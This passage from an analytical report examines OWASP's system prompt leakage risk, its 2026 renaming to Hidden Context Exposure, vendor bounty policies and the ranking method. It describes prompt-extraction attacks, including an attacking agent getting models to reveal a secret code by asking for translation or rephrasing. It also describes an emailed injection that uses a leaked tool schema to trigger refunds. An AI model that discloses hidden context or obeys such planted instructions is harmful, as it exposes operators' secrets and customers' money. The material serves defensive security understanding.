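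The agent succeeded with 296 models, about 86% of those it could test. Another 17 were unavailable or unsuitable. Many models revealed the code when the agent asked them to translate or rephrase their instructions. Of 300 successes, including four with models released later, 170 involved a language other than English. Nayan and colleagues tested AdvGuard only with English messages, so its performance against attacks involving other languages is unknown.

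The 50 models that kept the code secret included many of the leading companies' newest, such as GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7. Their predecessors GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.5 had all revealed it. In the last general phase of the campaign, the agent tried about 2,700 more conversations and succeeded only once.

This is good evidence that some recent models resist a kind of attack that works on most others, but it doesn't show that they can keep every secret from every attacker. Zoppi Serpa and colleagues used only one attacking agent, and a more capable one might have succeeded. They counted only exact copies of the code, so they would have missed a partial or encoded leak. The code also had no stated purpose, and a model might treat a code labelled as a bank password differently.

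### What the experiments leave untested

All of these experiments measure how well the prompt is kept secret. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their scores do not directly measure how useful a leaked prompt is to an attacker, and they suggest testing whether it helps someone copy the application. None of the experiments tests OWASP's main argument, which would require comparing an application that keeps its controls in the prompt with one that enforces them in code, and counting the unauthorised transfers or stolen records in each.

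For a simple rule such as the transfer limit, an experiment is hardly necessary to support the argument. It is still uncertain how often developers write the necessary checks correctly, whether they remember every action that needs one, and how much harm the change prevents in real applications. Some rules are also hard to express in code. For example, a program can compare two amounts of money more easily than it can decide whether a reply counts as medical advice.

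### The conflict with OWASP's advice on prompt injection

OWASP's entry on system prompt leakage recommends avoiding system prompts as a means of controlling behaviour "where possible", which seems to conflict with the entry on prompt injection in the same list. The first measure in that entry is to constrain the model's behaviour through the system prompt. Developers should specify the model's role and limits there and tell it to ignore attempts to change its core instructions. Both risks are still in the 2026 edition, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*.

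The leakage entry's advice against using system prompts to control behaviour is too broad if taken literally. System prompts exist to control behaviour, and a developer who wants a polite assistant that sticks to banking has few simpler ways to get one. The recommendation's heading is narrower and refers to "strict behavior control". The prompt injection entry describes its measures as ways to reduce the impact of attacks and says it is unclear whether any method can prevent them completely. It also recommends least privilege and human approval for high-risk actions.

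The two entries are compatible if the prompt guides the model but is never the final safeguard. Deep and colleagues' results partly support this reading, because several imperfect defences together limited leaks far better than any one of them alone, except the output filter. A developer can apply it by asking what would happen if the model ignored a given instruction in the prompt. If the assistant would only be rude or go off topic, the instruction can stay in the prompt without further protection, but if money would leave an account, the payment service also needs a check.

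## Is it a vulnerability? Vendor rules, critiques and the 2026 revision

If a bank enforces its transfer limit in code, a customer who extracts the assistant's system prompt gains almost nothing. A leak should therefore rarely matter much to a developer who follows OWASP's advice, which makes it doubtful that a leak on its own is a vulnerability. Software companies have to decide whether it is, because researchers send them extracted prompts and hope for a reward.

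### How companies classify a leaked prompt

Microsoft gives the plainest answer. In the severity classification its security staff use to sort reports about AI systems, Microsoft states that extracting a service's system prompt "is not considered to be a vulnerability", however it is done. It rates extracting another user's confidential messages as "important". The ratings seem to differ because extracting those messages violates another customer's privacy, while extracting a system prompt exposes text Microsoft wrote itself.

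Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program*, last revised in April 2026, offers $250 to $30,000 for flaws in the company's Copilot assistant. Reports that typically earn nothing include attempts to leak the system prompt, prompt injections that affect only the attacker, and disclosures of server names, IP addresses and most error traces. Such information can still be useful to an attacker, who can use a server name to plan an attack, for example, but Microsoft won't normally pay for it by itself.

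Microsoft makes no explicit exception for a prompt that contains a credential. A researcher who found a working key could presumably report the key as ordinary information disclosure, for which the same programme pays up to $12,000.

Under its October 2023 criteria, Google accepted reports of prompt extraction "only when sensitive information is present in the extracted preamble" (the preamble is the system prompt). This rule is close to OWASP's own reasoning, but researchers can't tell whether a prompt qualifies until they have extracted it. Google has since launched a separate reward programme for its AI products, so the 2023 criteria may no longer apply.

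When Yang and colleagues reported the results of their six-platform survey, two Chinese companies, Alibaba and Baidu, classified the leaks as medium-severity vulnerabilities. The other four companies (OpenAI, Quora, ByteDance and Tencent) acknowledged the reports but assigned no severity. Yang and colleagues quote OpenAI's public policy that model safety issues are not "individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed" and so fit poorly in a bounty programme. That policy concerns model safety in general. It explains why OpenAI might not pay for a leaked prompt, but doesn't establish whether the company considers the leak a security problem.

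These positions conflict less than they appear to. Microsoft was classifying prompts it had written for its own services, while Alibaba and Baidu host prompts written by their customers, who may reasonably expect the platform to keep them private. The two Open WebUI flaws similarly exposed prompts that belonged to the organisations running the software. Yang and colleagues also reported every confirmed leak, from harmless instructions to API keys, so the medium rating doesn't show how Alibaba or Baidu would treat a harmless prompt by itself.

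### Overlap with other entries

OWASP's 2025 entry traces the risk to underlying faults: disclosure of sensitive information, bypassed guardrails and poor separation of privileges. Other entries on the list already cover most of these. A stolen API key is sensitive information disclosure. Someone who talks the model out of its rules has used prompt injection, and an assistant with access to more records than it needs has excessive agency, OWASP's term for giving a model too many tools, permissions or freedoms. Without these faults, a leak exposes only a prompt with nothing sensitive in it, which OWASP does not regard as the real risk. In 2024, Krishna Sankar suggested adding to existing entries instead, which would have avoided most of this duplication.

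The best reply is that OWASP wrote the list to teach developers. A developer about to paste a database password into a prompt is more likely to recognise the mistake in an entry about system prompts than in a general one about disclosure. *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 全覽* (Eric, 2026), a Chinese-language guide, says that the disclosure entry covers what leaks and this one covers a particularly common place it leaks from.

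That justifies the overlap in a teaching document, but it causes trouble when people use the categories to count problems. A tester who finds an API key in a prompt could file it under either entry, so two testers could produce different totals for the same application.

### What the old name suggested

The name "System Prompt Leakage" presents the leak as the problem, but the entry's text tells developers to worry about something else. A developer who reads only the name might add a line telling the model to keep its instructions secret, or buy a filter, and leave the password in the prompt. *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), from Invicti, a company that sells application-security testing, similarly argues that the old name implied "a narrow, containable problem", in which an attacker learns the instructions and nothing more follows.

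About half the leaking applications in the six-platform survey had a secrecy instruction, so developers do try to hide their prompts. But there is no sign that OWASP's title gave them the idea. Hiding the prompt is an obvious thing to try, and custom GPTs had secrecy instructions before the entry existed.

### Developers who publish their prompts

Some companies voluntarily publish some of their system prompts. Anthropic has published those of its Claude apps since August 2024. xAI put prompts for its chatbot Grok on GitHub in May 2025, after an unauthorised change to the prompt led Grok to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. xAI said this would let the public review changes to the prompts.

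The published prompts are good evidence that many instructions don't need to be secret, since a popular assistant can work with its main instructions public. But they don't show that every company could publish everything it gives its model. The companies that published their prompts chose what to release and could check it first. In 2025, for example, Anthropic's published prompts left out the descriptions of Claude's tools. General instructions about tone and safety also differ from an insurer's rules for spotting fraud, which would be less effective if every claimant could read them.

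### Prompts as intellectual property

For some developers, a leak is harmful even if the prompt contains no secrets or security rules. Yang and colleagues compare the system prompt to the core program logic of conventional software and call it critical intellectual property. The comparison fits custom GPTs especially well.

Microsoft rates the theft of a highly confidential model as critical, and Google's 2023 criteria covered the extraction of a proprietary model's exact architecture or weights. Neither vendor gives system prompts the same protection. This makes sense for companies whose models cost far more to create than their prompts, but the builder of a custom GPT owns only the prompt.

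OWASP's advice doesn't help this builder much. The builder can move an API key to a separate service, but the wording that makes the product work has to stay where the model can read it. Some of the product's value could move into a private database or a server-side calculation, but the builder would have to rely on secrecy or the law to protect the rest. The harm is commercial and falls mainly on the builder, so it is debatable whether a list of security risks should cover it.

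### Leaks as reconnaissance

Security companies mostly defend the category on different grounds, arguing that a leak helps an attacker prepare. Meiri (2026) writes in *The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026* that attackers increasingly map an application's logic, tools and guardrails before they exploit it, and that defenders should try to detect this probing early. Meiri's employer, Akamai, sells a firewall for AI applications. HackerDNA, which trains security testers, calls extraction "a fun demo" in its *OWASP LLM Top 10 (2026)*, but treats leaked tool names and inputs as a serious finding because they make the next attack precise.

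Suppose a shop's assistant reads incoming email and can issue refunds. An attacker who knows only this might email it a vague instruction to refund an order. An attacker who has also extracted the tool's schema, which describes what the tool does and which inputs it takes, can name the tool and supply an order number and an amount in the right format. This precision helps most when the attacker can't see the result and try again, as with an instruction planted in someone else's inbox. Even so, the shop loses money only if the assistant can issue the refund without another check.

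Yang and colleagues raise a similar concern about leaked defence rules. If a platform gives the same rules to many applications, a leak from one could help an attacker target all of them.

These are good reasons to record a leak and look at what it revealed. They don't make every leak a vulnerability, because reconnaissance helps an attacker only if there is a weakness to exploit.

### Hidden Context Exposure

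In the new edition, which OWASP (2026) dates to 3 August 2026, the entry is now LLM08:2026 Hidden Context Exposure and covers everything in the context window that the user is not meant to see. According to SecureFlag's *Hidden Context Exposure Vulnerability in LLM*, a guide from another training company, this includes the system prompt, other developer instructions, tool schemas and text retrieved from policy documents or a knowledge base.

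The wider scope reflects how companies now build these applications. An insurer's assistant might look up a passage from the internal claims manual to answer a customer's question without showing the passage, but the customer may be able to extract it in the same way as a system prompt. Unlike a fixed prompt, the retrieved text changes with each question, so a persistent customer could collect the manual piece by piece. The insurer can protect retrieved text better than a system prompt, because it can check what the customer is allowed to read before retrieving anything and so keep restricted passages out of the context window.

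Tool schemas are harder to withhold because the model needs them to use the tools. SecureFlag recommends giving the model only the tools and inputs that each task requires and keeping details of roles and permissions out of the tool descriptions. In the refund example, the description wouldn't mention that supervisors can approve larger amounts, and the refund service would apply that rule.

Under SecureFlag's definition, exposure becomes relevant to security when the context contains or reveals secrets, policy logic, tool definitions or other details that materially increase what an attacker can do. Severity ranges from informational, for a leak with no secrets or security-relevant logic, to critical. The critical level covers leaks involving embedded credentials, or authorization that depends on secrecy, that lead to large-scale data theft or greater privileges in a connected system. Invicti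 also lists remote code execution as an outcome at this level.

By these criteria, the Bing chatbot's codename and rules of conduct would rate as informational or close to it. The travel planner's map key would rank higher because it was a working credential. It would probably still fall below critical, since it gave access to a paid map service and not to customers' records. A prompt that contained a password for an entire customer database could be critical.

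### Which objections the revision answers

The severity scale largely resolves the objection that a leak alone may not be a vulnerability, because the leak of a harmless prompt can be recorded as informational. Google's 2023 criteria would similarly have excluded such a leak from rewards. Microsoft's rule still differs, since it applies to system prompts regardless of what they contain.

The new name is only a partial improvement. It covers more of what the model reads, but "exposure" still describes the leak and not the design mistake behind it, so a developer could conclude from the title that the context needs better hiding. The text, as Invicti quotes it, advises practitioners to assume that hidden context is discoverable and that its contents "should not be considered a secret". Publishing a prompt is compatible with that advice, so the examples of Anthropic and xAI support it.

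The overlap with other entries has grown, because retrieved documents also fall under the entry on vectors and embeddings, and tool schemas fall under excessive agency. OWASP now presents this overlap as part of the explanation. Eric describes a diagram in the new edition that arranges the ten risks in rings, with ways into a system on the outside, amplifiers in the middle and final impacts at the centre. Hidden context exposure is in the middle ring because it often worsens prompt injection, sensitive information disclosure, excessive agency or improper output handling (passing a model's output to other software without checking it).

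This describes the risk more accurately than the 2025 entry did. It also makes the entry's rank harder to interpret, because the damage from an amplifier depends on the application's other weaknesses. The same leaked schema could be trivial at one company and the start of a serious theft at another.

The revision still largely leaves out intellectual property. SecureFlag's recommendations include monitoring and limits on repeated requests, which could slow down someone copying a prompt. But the main advice is still to put nothing secret in the context, and a builder whose product is the prompt can't follow it.

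There is also disagreement about the edition's general advice, which is to build a system that stays safe when someone fools the model. Constantin (2026), in *The hardest AI security problems now live in what an agent is*, summarises the version from Steve Wilson, the project's founder: read-only tools, requests made under the user's own identity, a policy check between the model and other systems, and human approval for hard-to-reverse actions. Constantin notes that Wilson is also an executive at Exabeam, a security company.

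Larry Maccherone, founder of the software company Lumenize, told ReversingLabs that he agrees with the principle but expects the industry to respond with ever more gates and approval steps. He argued that nobody can approve all of an agent's behaviour in advance because it is new each time the agent runs, so developers should invest in detecting failures quickly and letting the system adapt. Dave Hayes of FusionAuth, which sells login software, replied in effect that permissions can be deterministic even when the model is not.

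Hayes has the better argument about the contents of a prompt. A company that quickly detects a leaked password can cancel it, but an attacker may already have used it. Maccherone's approach is more useful for rules that code can't easily enforce, such as a ban on medical advice, because the company has to learn from the replies that go wrong.

### How OWASP ranked the new entry

OWASP based three-quarters of the 2026 ranking on the community vote and a quarter on records of real incidents. Wilson told ReversingLabs that the project collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms involving AI. It then built automated classifiers to read them, which found enough detail to sort 6,639. The ranking excluded the other 1,075, about 14%.

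The project leaders gave the vote more weight because they feared that one noisy year of data could wrongly override the judgment of hundreds of practitioners. They thought giving the data a quarter of the weight was enough to move an entry when the data and the vote differed widely. When OWASP (2026) promoted the edition in September, Wilson described the change as testing the community's expertise against real incidents.

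Voters ranked prompt injection first, but on incidents alone it would have missed the top ten, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. OWASP's explanation is that companies work hard to prevent prompt injection, so fewer successful attacks reach a public database. That may be right, but the count would also be low if voters had overestimated the risk. Misinformation received few votes but had many incidents.

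OWASP cannot have produced the final order by simply averaging the two sets of ranks. Prompt injection was first in the vote and no better than eleventh in the incident data, which would give it an average of at least 3.5:

0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11 = 3.5

If the weights applied to rankings, sensitive information disclosure, on which the vote and the data agreed, would have averaged about 2 and taken first place. It came second overall, so the weights presumably apply to more detailed scores, such as the share of votes or incidents. A reader therefore can't work out an entry's place in the vote from its final position.

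Hidden context exposure is eighth, one place lower than system prompt leakage was in 2025. Misinformation and unbounded consumption, which concerns runaway computing costs, both moved above it, while improper output handling fell below it. Meiri counts it among the risks that have "risen in prominence", although its scope has grown while its rank has fallen. Invicti and Infosecurity Magazine compare the vote with the incident data for several other entries but not for this one, so their accounts don't show which of the two lowered its rank.

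The incident data probably undercount this category. Public vulnerability databases depend heavily on what companies and researchers report as vulnerabilities, and under Microsoft's rules a leaked system prompt isn't one. The Open WebUI flaws have entries because someone decided that an administrator's prompt deserved protection. The same exposure may leave no public record for OWASP to count if another company treats it as normal behaviour.
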